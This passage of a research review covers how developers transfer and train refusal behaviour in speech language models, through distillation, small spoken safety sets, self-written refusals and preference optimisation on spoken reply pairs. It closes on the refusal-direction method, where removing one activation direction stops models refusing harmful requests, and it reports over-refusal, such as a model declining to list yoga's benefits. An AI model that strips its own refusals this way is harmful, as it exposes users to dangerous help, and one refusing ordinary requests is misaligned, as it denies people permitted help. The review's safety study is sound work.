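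Training left Llama frozen and changed only the speech components. The researchers started the speech encoder from Whisper. They started the adapter from the part of Whisper that turns sound into text tokens, which other developers discard. The adapter turns each recording into 448 vectors that Llama takes as input.

Training combined two losses. One pulls the last $N$ of the 448 vectors towards the $N$ token vectors of the transcript. Transcripts in the evaluation set averaged about 15 tokens, so this loss leaves more than 90 percent of the vectors free to carry other information, such as tone. The other loss is the distillation itself, in a simplified form. Llama turns its final hidden state $h$ into probabilities by multiplying it by a fixed matrix $O$ and normalising the result. Teacher and student share that matrix, so if their hidden states match, their predictions match too. The researchers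 therefore minimised

$$\big\|h_S - h_T\big\|^2$$

at the position where the model predicts the first token of its reply. This needs far less computation than comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

Comparing the student's and teacher's hidden states at the first token makes sense for refusals, but it guarantees the same output probabilities only when the distance between the states is zero. Two student states equally far from the teacher's can give "Sorry" very different probabilities. The loss also never compares later tokens directly, so it relies on the first hidden state to encode how the rest of the reply will go.

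Both losses were necessary. With the first loss alone, DiVA often produced incoherent text. With distillation alone, it answered spoken questions almost as well as the full model but ignored typed instructions. When the researchers typed a request to translate the speech, this version replied in the right language 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the full model. This could matter for safety because developers often put safety rules in typed instructions.

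The full DiVA model kept much of Llama's ability to answer questions and follow instructions. On questions spoken by Americans, it was right 54.6 percent of the time, against 48.0 percent for SALMONN and 44.2 percent for Qwen2-Audio. Its lead over Qwen2-Audio was about 10 points across accents, and Llama's advantage over Qwen's text model explained only about half of that. In a sample of 50 replies, Qwen-Audio ignored the instructions and transcribed the question 30 percent of the time, while DiVA never did. In blind comparisons with Qwen2-Audio, 53 people preferred DiVA's answers 72 percent of the time.

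DiVA also inherited a fault from Llama 3, which tends to write Chinese and Japanese translations in the Latin alphabet. DiVA did no better than chance on sarcasm and humour, where tone carries much of the meaning.

Held and colleagues described harmless replies as one of the behaviours they wanted to transfer, but they tested only question answering, classification, translation and user preference, not refusals. Safety transfer can therefore only be inferred from their results. This inference is less certain than the one for question answering, because Common Voice consists of read sentences and probably contains few harmful requests. The adapter had little training on refusals, so they had to follow from a good general match between speech and text.

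In VoiceBench, DiVA refused typed and spoken AdvBench requests at nearly equal rates, which supports the inference for blunt requests. Its other abilities transferred less well. On open-ended questions, a judge model scoring answers from 1 to 5 gave DiVA 4.68 for typed questions and 3.67 for spoken ones. Mispronounced words lowered its score on these questions by a further 17 percent. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the harmful requests with mispronunciations, so the spoken refusal rate applies only to clear synthetic speech.

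### Learning from the student's own replies

DiVA's backbone never changed, so the teacher and the student were the same model with different inputs. When speech training has changed an assistant's backbone, distillation from the original text model can serve as a repair. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding speech abilities degrades text knowledge, especially for spoken questions, and that distillation helps preserve it. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) found that distillation reduces this forgetting more effectively than ordinary training on fixed text.

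There is a difficulty with training on replies that the teacher wrote. During training the student always continues the teacher's words, but in use it continues its own. If the teacher's reply begins with "Sorry", the student never learns what to do after it has begun with "Sure". Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-OPD*, let the student write the replies instead. The student is Qwen3-Omni, and the teacher is the text model Qwen3 of the same size, which reads the transcript and scores every token the student wrote by

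$$\ln p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p_S(y_t \mid a, y_{<t}).$$

With the probabilities from the earlier example, "Sure" scores $\ln(0.1/0.6) \approx -1.79$ and "Sorry" scores $\ln(0.9/0.4) \approx 0.81$. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely. The student would produce "Sure" 60 percent of the time, so most of its attempts would receive a strong correction. But the teacher scores each token given the words before it. If a reply has already begun to comply, the teacher, like the student, may give further compliance a high probability, and the correction to later tokens would be weak.

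Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni's backbone and froze its speech encoder and adapter, the reverse of DiVA. They rewrote nearly 28,000 requests in a conversational style, converted them to synthetic speech, and had the student write four replies to each. The table shows how far the student fell short of the text model on average across three benchmarks of reasoning, conversation and general assistance. The last column shows the student's accuracy on questions about sound, music and speech.

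| Training | Shortfall, spoken (%) | Shortfall, typed (%) | VoiceBench score, spoken | Audio questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 5.5 | 89.2 | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuning on reference replies | 22.8 | 17.5 | 82.7 | 60.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the text model's replies | 19.6 | 15.0 | 83.3 | 59.9 |
| Divergence from the text model | 20.2 | 15.8 | 83.0 | 60.0 |
| X-OPD | 3.4 | 1.0 | 89.3 | 69.3 |

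The method in the fourth row uses the same kind of divergence as the loss at the start of this section, and it made the model worse, so using a good text teacher is not enough. The baselines may have had less tuning than the researchers' own method, but all three did badly in the same way, mostly on conversations with several turns.

VoiceBench includes the AdvBench requests as one of seven sets, and Cao and colleagues reported only the average across all seven. Qwen3-Omni already refused nearly all such requests, so its refusal rate could hardly rise. A large loss of refusals is also unlikely, because the average did not change. The study gives no direct evidence that its method can restore refusals to a speech model that has lost them.

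### How much safety data a speech model needs

Distillation assumes that the text model already refuses harmful requests. If it doesn't, a developer has to teach refusals with examples, and spoken examples are scarce. *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri et al., Interspeech 2025) shows how much a small number of them can achieve.

They connected a speech encoder to two Google text models, FLAN-T5-large (800 million parameters) and FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion). After training the systems to recognise speech, they used 150 hours of synthetic spoken instructions with written replies to train them to answer questions. For safety fine-tuning, they used 6,600 harmful questions in synthetic speech, each with a written refusal. The questions average about two seconds each and total 4 hours. They make up about 4 percent of the examples, close to the 5 percent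 that was enough in earlier work on text models.

| Text model | Safe replies before safety fine-tuning (%) | Safe replies after (%) | Text-only model with safety training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 48.4 | 85.3 | 91.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 59.1 | 97.0 | 97.8 |

The larger model almost matched its text-only counterpart, while the smaller one remained 6 points behind. But the test had only 66 questions, so a score of 97.0 percent means 64 safe replies, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 99 percent. The test questions came from the same text collections and speech synthesis systems as the training questions, and the researchers scored written replies. The language model that judged safety identified only 65 percent of the replies that people had marked as unsafe, so the true shares of safe replies were probably lower.

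Alexos and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless requests after this training. Their 4 hours may be a fair estimate of what it takes to make a small model refuse blunt spoken questions, but not of what it takes to make it refuse only harmful ones. More examples do not guarantee safety. In the experiments with Reshaping Representation Space, fine-tuning on 1,400 full replies made Qwen2.5-Omni answer more harmful questions.

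### Whose refusals to copy

The refusals in that training came from existing text collections. A developer could instead have the model write its own, which several studies of text models suggest works better. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human-written refusals with ones the model produced when told to refuse, while training a 1.9-billion-parameter model for the Chinese video platform Bilibili. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training it towards them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. The self-generated refusals avoided both problems. The researchers give no figures for the comparison.

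Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, provide both figures and a theoretical argument. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over complete replies to a harmful request, $\alpha$ the probability that a safety filter accepts a reply, and $p^+$ the model's distribution over accepted replies. For any training target $r$ that contains only accepted replies,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\ln\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

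The term $-\ln\alpha$ is the same whoever writes the replies, and is about 2.3 for a model that replies safely one time in ten. The other term is zero only when the target consists of the model's own accepted replies, so outside replies always require a larger change. Lee and colleagues note that a smaller change does not guarantee better behaviour.

They told the model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse to answer, kept the replies that a safety filter accepted, and fine-tuned the model on those replies with the instruction removed. They also trained on the model's own answers to harmless prompts. The table compares the result on Qwen3-8B with three methods that use outside material. The unsafe answer rates come from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the over-refusal rates come from XSTest.

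| Training | Source of the safe replies | Unsafe answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.1 | 0.4 |
| DirectRefusal | existing refusals with a fixed opening | 24.4 | 37.6 |
| SafeChain | a much larger model | 41.2 | 1.2 |
| STAR-1 | a larger model, best 1,000 examples | 24.4 | 6.8 |
| ThinkSafe | the model itself | 9.1 | 1.2 |

ThinkSafe had the lowest unsafe answer rate and tied for the lowest over-refusal rate among the trained versions. The methods also differ in their prompts, the amount of data and whether the refusals include reasoning, so the source of the replies can't explain the whole difference. In a more controlled experiment, two models of similar size were each trained on the other's replies. Safety could still improve, but reasoning got worse each time, by 22.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

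In *Safety for Whom?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion and compared two versions. The model wrote its own refusals in both, but the answers to about 5,000 harmless prompts came from an outside model in one version and from Qwen3-8B itself in the other. Using the model's own answers reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2 to 5.2 percent, while the unsafe answer rate rose modestly. Those answers had also passed a filter that the outside model's had not, so the improvement may come from the filter as well as the source.

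In one version of the same study's experiment, the researchers trained the model on its own refusals without any harmless examples, and over-refusal rose from 2 to 74 percent. A model apparently needs to train on its own helpful answers to harmless requests as much as on its own refusals.

All of this evidence comes from text models and still needs testing in speech. Two speech results are consistent with it, though neither measured refusals. Lu and colleagues' adapter trained well on the backbone's own replies but broke down on another model's. Cao and colleagues got better results from a teacher of the student's own size than from a much larger and stronger version of Qwen3, with a spoken shortfall of 3.4 percent compared with 5.6 percent. A direct test would be to train one speech model twice on the same harmful and harmless recordings, once with its backbone's replies and once with outside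 ones, and then measure the unsafe answer rate and the over-refusal rate on new recordings.

### From a written refusal to a spoken one

A speech-in, speech-out model still has to say the refusal. The usual way to teach it is to convert written replies to audio with speech synthesis software and train the speech decoder to reproduce them. If $y$ is the written refusal and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the speech tokens of the synthetic recording, training minimises

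$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln q(s_j \mid y, s_{<j}),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the decoder gives to each speech token. In a thinker–talker design, a decoder that can voice ordinary replies should need few refusals, because the backbone has already decided what to say. An interleaved model uses the same weights to write and to speak, so training it on spoken refusals can also change when it refuses. Its training set therefore needs spoken answers to harmless requests too.

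Distillation can apply to the words of a spoken reply if the model writes them as text before speaking them. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, describe what they believe is the first distillation of a text model into a speech-to-speech model. Their model takes in speech without a transcript, then writes each word of its reply as text and speaks it before moving to the next. The teacher reads the transcript and supplies target probabilities for each piece of text, and training uses the divergence from the start of this section.

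Chou and colleagues transcribed the model's speech and checked its factual knowledge, such as whether it ended a factual sentence correctly. Distillation improved the results in both speech and text. The study had no refusals to transfer because it started from versions of Qwen3 that had not gone through assistant training and tested how they continued a recording. None of the distillation studies in this section measured refusals in spoken replies.

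Refusals written for a screen also tend to suit speech badly, because a listener can't skim them. Li and colleagues give an example from their model, which answered a question about making a computer virus with a definition of a virus, a legal warning and a list of protective measures. Even in an abridged English translation, the refusal is 61 words long. It would take about 24 seconds to say at 2.5 words a second, the average speed of the harmful requests in VoiceBench.

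A spoken version could be "I can't help with making a virus. I can explain how to protect your computer, if you'd like." It takes about seven seconds, starts with the refusal in case the user interrupts, and offers the advice instead of reciting it. Links, headings and numbered lists must also be removed, and symbols and phone numbers need to be written in a form that the synthesis software can pronounce. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o for this kind of conversion on the VoiceBench questions before synthesising them.

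If another model shortens the refusals, they again become text the backbone didn't write, with the disadvantages that Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues describe. It is probably safer to have the backbone write short, speakable refusals itself, for instance by telling it that it is a voice assistant. Its helpful answers need to be written the same way, or the model could learn to associate a conversational style with refusing.

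Finally, the synthetic recordings need checking. Cao and colleagues transcribed their synthetic requests and discarded any in which more than 5 percent of the words were wrong. This filter would be too lenient for refusals. If the 61-word reply about viruses were synthesized with "can" in place of "cannot", its error rate would be only 1.6 percent, and the recording would pass even though it now offered help. A better filter would also run a safety classifier on the transcript to confirm that the reply is still a refusal.

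## Preference optimisation on paired spoken replies

Distillation trains a speech model to choose its words, and separate training teaches it to voice them. Some researchers think this leaves out too much of what a speaking model does. Text training doesn't cover tone of voice, pauses or interruptions, and a text model never produces audio tokens. Text preference data also contains a lot that can't be said aloud, such as bullet points and code, and it divides conversations into separate turns, though speakers hesitate and overlap. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, therefore trained a speaking model on pairs of spoken replies to the same conversation, one better than the other. For safety, the better reply would be a spoken refusal and the worse one a spoken harmful answer.

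### The DPO objective

Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each reply is a sequence of audio tokens and, in most designs, text tokens. Direct preference optimisation minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

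Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. Each fraction therefore measures how much training has changed the probability of one reply. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. When $\beta$ is large, a small change brings the loss near zero, so the model stays closer to its starting point.

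Suppose the user asks aloud how to get into a neighbour's email account. The preferred reply is a spoken "I can't help with that", and the rejected one is a spoken explanation of how to do it. The table gives invented log-probabilities for the two replies, with $\beta = 0.3$.

| | Spoken refusal | Spoken harmful answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −35 | 0.69 |
| After training, refusal more likely | −38 | −41 | 0.09 |
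| After training, both less likely | −42 | −45 | 0.09 |

Before training, both fractions equal 1, so the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0) = 0.69$, although the harmful answer is about 150 times as likely as the refusal. In the second row, the refusal has gained 2 and the harmful answer has lost 6. The difference is 8, so the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.3 \times 8) = 0.09$. The refusal is now 20 times as likely as the harmful answer.

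The third row has the same loss and the same ratio between the two replies, but both replies have become less likely. The lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair, and the DPO loss does not determine which ones. They could be other refusals, other harmful answers or garbled speech.

### Training Moshi on its users' conversations

Wu and colleagues put Moshi, the full-duplex model, online for a large number of users. They let the users talk about anything but asked them not to share personal information. They transcribed what the users said, with a timestamp for each word, and then deleted the users' recordings for privacy.

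Mistral Large 2, a text model, read the transcripts and scored each of Moshi's turns for helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, following instructions, tone, interrupting the user and failing to answer. It also wrote a justification and flagged problematic turns. Language models are unreliable at reading timestamps, so the researchers also used an ordinary program to find interruptions and long silences.

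In each pair, the rejected reply was what Moshi had done. If the content was at fault, Mistral Large 2 used the criticism to write a corrected reply, with instructions to keep it short, informal and cheerful. If Moshi had interrupted, the preferred reply started after the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral Large 2 wrote an answer as the preferred reply. The researchers then used speech synthesis to recreate the users' turns with each word at its original time, and to speak the new replies in Moshi's voice.

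This produced 154,301 pairs from distinct points in conversations. Of these, 57 percent had only a timing problem, usually silence, 20 percent had only a content problem, and 23 percent had both. For the final model, the researchers cut the number of silence pairs and trained on 93,490 pairs, 73 percent of which had a content problem. They do not say how many pairs concerned safety.

The original plan was to score whole replies, text and audio tokens together, but early experiments were unstable and gave poor results. The final objective uses only the probability of the text tokens, given the audio around them, and divides each reply's term by its length.

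### Changes in safety, accuracy and conversation

Wu and colleagues transcribed Moshi's spoken replies and scored the transcripts, so their results are among the few that provide evidence about what a model says in its spoken output. The WildGuard classifier labelled each reply as refusing or complying. ALERT contains harmful requests in 32 categories, while XSTest contains both harmful and harmless requests. The factual score is the average accuracy on three question sets.

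| Training | Pairs | ALERT (%) | XSTest (%) | Factual (%) | Words before a long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.0 | 61.8 | 36.1 | 20.8 |
| Pairs differing only in content | 30,045 | 79.9 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 26.5 |
| Interrupting against waiting | 16,177 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 37.2 | 26.1 |
| Silence against answering | 72,223 | 84.5 | 69.8 | 39.4 | 88.5 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 39.2 | 51.4 |
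| Final mix, audio tokens also scored | 93,490 | 81.6 | 58.2 | 35.3 | – |

The final mix raised the average of the two safety scores from 70.9 to 77.8 and the factual score by about 3 points. In one example, a user asks about breaking into a house to steal something. The original model replies, "I can give you tips on breaking into a house", while the trained model declines and offers to help with something else. Compared with the original model, safety improved by 24 percent on requests about kidnapping and 17 percent on suicide, but fell by 1 percent on drugs, which remained among the weakest categories.

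The XSTest score is harder to interpret because it combines correct refusals with correct answers. If the spoken version kept all 450 prompts, a model that never refused would score 55.6 by answering the 250 safe ones. Moshi started only about 6 points above that and ended about 15 above. Wu and colleagues report no separate over-refusal rate, so the gain could come from refusing more harmful requests, fewer harmless ones, or both.

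The data comparison makes it hard to attribute the gain to safety pairs. Training on pairs that differed only in content lowered the XSTest score to 55.4, about what a model that never refuses would get. Most of the improvement came from pairs in which Moshi had stayed silent and should have answered. Some content pairs may have taught Moshi to refuse less, because the judge could mark a reply down for being overly defensive. The preferred reply in a silence pair was often a complete answer by Mistral Large 2, and some of those answers were presumably refusals. A model that speaks more readily also has more chances to refuse. The silence set was more than twice as large as the content set, which may explain part of the difference.

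These pairs could teach Moshi when to speak as well as what to say, even though the objective ignored audio tokens, because Moshi's text stream records timing. The stream has one position for every 80 milliseconds. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) explains that most positions hold padding and that each word is placed at the moment Moshi says it. A silent reply is therefore all padding, and a late one is padding followed by words.

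Preference optimisation also made Moshi talk faster and for longer. Training on the silence pairs alone more than quadrupled the number of words before a long pause, and training on the final mix more than doubled it. Raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 2 reduced this number to 34.5 and gave an average safety score of 79.3, but factual accuracy fell by one point. The larger value looks like the better setting for a developer who prioritises safety. More training did not always help, since some runs reached their best scores about 30 percent of the way through the data.

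To test whole conversations, people talked to the original and trained models for 30 seconds to more than two minutes. Some topics were deliberately unsafe, and the speakers could put pressure on the model if it refused. Other people then rated the transcripts without hearing the voices, so the evaluation did not cover tone. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained model scored higher for coherence, engagement and helpfulness. In longer ones it remained more engaging, but the other two scores were mixed, which makes sense because the pairs mostly corrected the first bad reply in a conversation.

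The researchers also used the same pairs to train a version of Moshi with a slightly different voice. Its average safety score rose by 11 points, more than the original's, but the number of words it spoke before a pause rose from 19.3 to 91.3. The mismatch between its written and spoken words increased from 3.8 to 5.9 percent, while for the original voice it fell from 5.7 to 4.9 percent. With a very different voice, training sometimes failed to converge. Spoken pairs are therefore less reusable than written ones, and a developer who changes an assistant's voice may have to synthesise them again.

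### One second of speech

Scoring audio tokens on the same pairs eliminated the gain in both the XSTest and factual scores. Token counts help explain this. Moshi's audio has 12.5 frames a second with 8 tokens each, or 100 audio tokens a second, while the words in a second of speech come to only three or four text tokens, according to *FLM-Audio* (2025). So about 97 percent of the tokens in a spoken reply represent sound. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) notes that only the first of the 8 audio tokens in each frame carries the content of the speech, and the other 7 carry acoustic detail.

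DPO gives the whole reply one score, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If $z$ is the expression inside $\sigma$, then for every token $t$ in the preferred reply,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ln \pi_\theta(y_{w,t})} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big),$$

and for every token in the rejected reply the derivative is the same with the opposite sign. With $\beta = 0.3$, it is 0.15 in size at the start of training, whether the token represents the word "can't" or a few milliseconds of timbre.

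"I can't help with that" takes about two seconds to say, so it has 200 audio tokens and six to eight text tokens. Only one or two words make it better than the harmful answer, but training raises the probability of all 200 audio tokens and lowers that of every audio token in the harmful answer, even though that answer sounded fine. Wu and colleagues' pairs probably made this worse. Their preferred replies often came from speech synthesis software and their rejected ones from Moshi, so training on the audio tokens would also have taught the model to prefer synthesised audio to Moshi's.

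In *WavAlign*, Chen and colleagues measured how text and audio tokens each change a model's weights during preference training. The text part of the update was much larger, even though there are far more audio tokens. The two parts also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so improving the words had no systematic effect on the voice. They argue that the audio part is mostly noise. The text tokens push the weights in a consistent direction from one pair to the next, while the audio tokens' effect has little to do with why people preferred the reply. Over many updates, this noise can still distort the timing and timbre of the voice, even as the content improves.

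Judging the voice directly is difficult. Chen and colleagues had two models answer 40 prompts eight times each, and had people and judge models rate the words and the sound separately. Among one model's replies to the same prompt, the rank correlation between people's ratings and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, their reward model, was 0.50 to 0.58 for words and 0.15 to 0.29 for sound. The replies also varied less in sound than in content, which left judges smaller differences to detect.

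### WavAlign's remedy

Chen and colleagues let preference training change the model only through its text tokens, and use ordinary supervised fine-tuning to keep the voice stable. At each step the model produces four spoken replies to a request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the audio from 1 to 5. Training raises the probability of replies that score above the group's average and lowers the rest. This is reinforcement learning and not DPO on fixed pairs, but the relative scores play the same role. The combined loss is

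$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}^{\text{text}},$$

where the supervised part covers text and audio tokens and the preference part covers only text.

The weight $\lambda$ changes during training. It is high when at least one reply is good and the scores are far apart, because only then do the scores give useful guidance:

$$\lambda = 0.8 \cdot \sigma\big(k(R_{\max} - 3)\big) \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{4}.$$

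$R_{\max}$ is the best score in the group, $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is the variance of the scores and $k$ sets how sharply the weight responds to quality. If the four replies score 2, 2, 2 and 3, the variance is 0.19 and $\lambda$ is about 0.02, so the step is almost entirely supervised. If they score 1, 1, 5 and 5, the variance reaches its maximum of 4 and $\lambda$ can approach 0.8. The researchers also average the weight over recent steps to prevent sudden jumps.

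They tested the method on Kimi-Audio and on *VITA-Audio* (Long, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which interleaves text and audio tokens. The table gives the share of spoken AdvBench requests that the models refused, their average score on five sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, and their score for expressive speech, which is the only one of the three that measures spoken output.

| Model and training | Refused (%) | Knowledge and reasoning | Expressive speech |
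|---|---|---|---|
| **VITA-Audio**, original | 94.1 | 55.0 | 2.55 |
| Supervised only | 99.2 | 50.7 | 2.59 |
| DPO, all tokens | 65.0 | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| DPO, text tokens | 71.3 | 54.4 | 2.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, all tokens | 96.3 | 55.4 | 2.43 |
| Reinforcement learning, text tokens | 96.3 | 56.2 | 2.56 |
| WavAlign | 97.1 | 57.6 | 2.91 |
| **Kimi-Audio**, original | 100.0 | 69.1 | 2.56 |
| DPO, all tokens | 88.5 | 61.8 | 1.70 |
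| Reinforcement learning, all tokens | 100.0 | 69.2 | 2.65 |
| WavAlign | 99.5 | 70.8 | 2.90 |

Reinforcement learning on all of VITA-Audio's tokens made its answers slightly better and its speech slightly worse, which is the drift that Chen and colleagues describe. The same training did not harm Kimi-Audio's voice. DPO on all tokens was far more destructive, damaging both models on every measure. Restricting DPO to text tokens avoided the damage to VITA-Audio's speech and most of the damage to its knowledge. WavAlign had the best knowledge and speech scores on both models. When people compared its VITA-Audio replies with the original model's, they preferred WavAlign's overall 69 percent of the time and the original's 18 percent.

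The drop in refusals is more worrying. After DPO on text tokens, VITA-Audio refused 71.3 percent of harmful requests, down from 94.1, although it answered ordinary questions about as well as before. Counting stock refusal phrases overstates such losses when a model starts producing nonsense. This may explain part of the even lower figure for DPO on all tokens, but it is less convincing for the text-only version, which still worked well. The training data is the more likely cause. Only 74 of the 13,510 training items come from the two sets labelled as safety data, and Chen and colleagues built each DPO pair from the best and worst of the model's own replies, with content and sound weighted equally. Their rubric for human raters puts a refusal without a reason in the lowest class for content. If the judge model applied a similar standard, a brief refusal could easily have become the rejected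 reply.

Preference training on general conversation can strengthen or weaken refusals. It improved them in Moshi, which refused poorly to begin with, but weakened them in VITA-Audio, which had refused well. Reinforcement learning on replies the model generated during training did not cause this loss, so training on fixed pairs appears riskier. Some of WavAlign's improvement in refusals may come from its supervised part, since supervised training alone reached 99.2 percent.

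### Words, timing and tone

Three groups have now found that leaving audio tokens out of the preference score gives better results. The third is the Step-Audio Team at StepFun, which describes its 130-billion-parameter model in *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025). DPO on all of the model's tokens made the text and the audio diverge, so the team excluded the audio tokens from the loss. It then averaged the weights of three versions of the model, with the DPO version making up only one eleventh of the average.

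Training on the text works because these models generate speech from it. When Long and colleagues hid all the text tokens from VITA-Audio while it generated sound, it produced random babble, and when they hid all but the relevant word, it pronounced that word correctly. Changing the written refusal should therefore change the spoken one. This weakens the argument that a speaking model must learn its words from spoken replies. A spoken pair and a written pair train much the same tokens, though the spoken pair trains them in the setting where the model will use them. *Voxtral* (2025) goes further by replacing the user's audio with a transcript and using a text reward model to choose between two sampled replies, which is reasonable for a model that only writes.

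A preference score over text tokens barely distinguishes two replies that have the same words but different tones. For example, one reply might be calm while the other has the soft, intimate voice that *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm* found in conversations with distressed users. Teaching a model to avoid the second voice requires training on audio tokens, which three groups found harmful or unhelpful.

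But those groups mostly applied judgments about content to sound. When the preference concerns sound, the audio tokens are the ones that matter. *NaturalFlow* (2026) uses the standard DPO objective on pairs of spoken translations to reduce disruptive pauses. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* combines separate rewards for meaning, audio quality and emotional consistency in one DPO objective for full-duplex models. Neither is a safety study, but a developer could try the same approach on unsafe tone. The main obstacle is finding a more reliable judge of tone than those Chen and colleagues tested.

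### Building safe and unsafe spoken pairs

As of December 2026, no published study appears to train a speech model only on pairs of spoken replies that differ in safety. Wu and colleagues come closest, but safety was one of seven qualities in their data. For SARSteer, Lin and colleagues paired harmful with harmless requests rather than safe with unsafe replies. It is therefore unknown how much such training would reduce unsafe spoken answers.

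The materials for a study exist. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) turned 100 safe spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns into 24,000 unsafe variants, each differing from its original in exactly one turn. GPT-4o wrote 40 replacements for every turn, covering eight categories, such as harassment, deception and self-harm, at five levels of severity. It received the whole dialogue, had to keep the conversation natural, and chose an emotion for each new turn. Speech synthesis software then spoke the new text in a copy of the original speaker's voice, and this recording replaced the original turn.

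Five people listened to each of 160 dialogues from the collection without knowing which were unsafe. They identified 97 percent of the unsafe ones, including all at the three highest severity levels, but also marked 15 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. Ivry and Watanabe built the collection to test audio models as safety judges and did not use it for training.

A developer could convert the collection into training pairs by making the original turn the preferred reply and the unsafe variant the rejected one. However, the dialogues start out harmless, so the pairs would mostly teach a model not to introduce hateful or dangerous remarks into an ordinary conversation. Teaching it to refuse harmful requests would require pairs in which the user's turn is harmful and the two possible replies are a refusal and a harmful answer. The collection also has only 100 underlying conversations, so the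 developer would need many more to avoid teaching the model those particular dialogues.

The two replies in a pair should sound alike, or the model may learn a difference in sound rather than in safety. In this collection, the unsafe turn may differ from the original in emotion as well as words. Ivry and Watanabe found that even resynthesising safe turns without changing the text raised the judges' safety scores by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is small but consistent, and training on thousands of pairs could amplify it. The simplest precaution is to synthesise both replies with the same software, voice and emotion. If the loss covers only text tokens, such differences matter less, though the model still receives the audio as context.

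The wording should come from the model itself where possible, because Li and colleagues found that human-written refusals made a text model refuse too often. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) proposes a similar rule for text models, with both replies sampled from the model and the preferred one chosen for being natural and helpful as well as safe. To teach a spoken style, *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained only on pairs in which one reply suited speech much better than the other. A safety dataset should instead pair replies that suit speech about equally well. If the refusals are always brief and the harmful answers always long, a model could lower the loss by saying less.

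To limit over-refusal, the set also needs pairs in which the user asks a harmless question that sounds alarming and the preferred reply is the helpful answer. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) does something similar for models that take images, with preference pairs for 53,101 safe and unsafe requests, including requests about an original image and an edited version of it. It draws candidate replies from nine different models for variety, which conflicts with the advice to use the model's own replies.

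A spoken dataset could include contrasts that no text dataset can offer. For example, a question about how to replace a ceiling light bulb could appear twice, once in an adult's voice and once in a child's. The preferred reply to the adult would give the instructions, and the preferred reply to the child would suggest fetching a grown-up. Because the words are the same in both, the model could lower the loss on both pairs only by using the voice.

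## Whether speech and text requests trigger the same refusal mechanism

A developer who freezes the text backbone, or distils its refusals into speech, relies on the backbone's refusal mechanism to work on spoken requests. If spoken requests bypass that mechanism, the developer has to teach refusal again with spoken examples, as Alexos and colleagues did with 6,600 synthetic questions. Researchers can't tell which is the case from unsafe answer rates, because a model that refuses 90 percent of spoken requests could be using the text mechanism or one it learned separately. Instead, they change a model's internal activations and check whether its refusals change.

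### The refusal direction in text models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, developed the method on 13 open text models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations just before the reply. The difference between the two averages is a vector $r$. With $\hat r$ for the same vector scaled to length 1, they could remove the direction from any activation $h$:

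$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h).$$

Suppose activations have only two components, and harmful requests average $(3, 1)$ while harmless ones average $(1, 1)$. Then $r = (2, 0)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, and removing the direction turns an activation of $(2.5, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$. The rest of the activation is unchanged.

Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for $r$. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusals on separate instructions while least affecting other behaviour. Removing it at every layer stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

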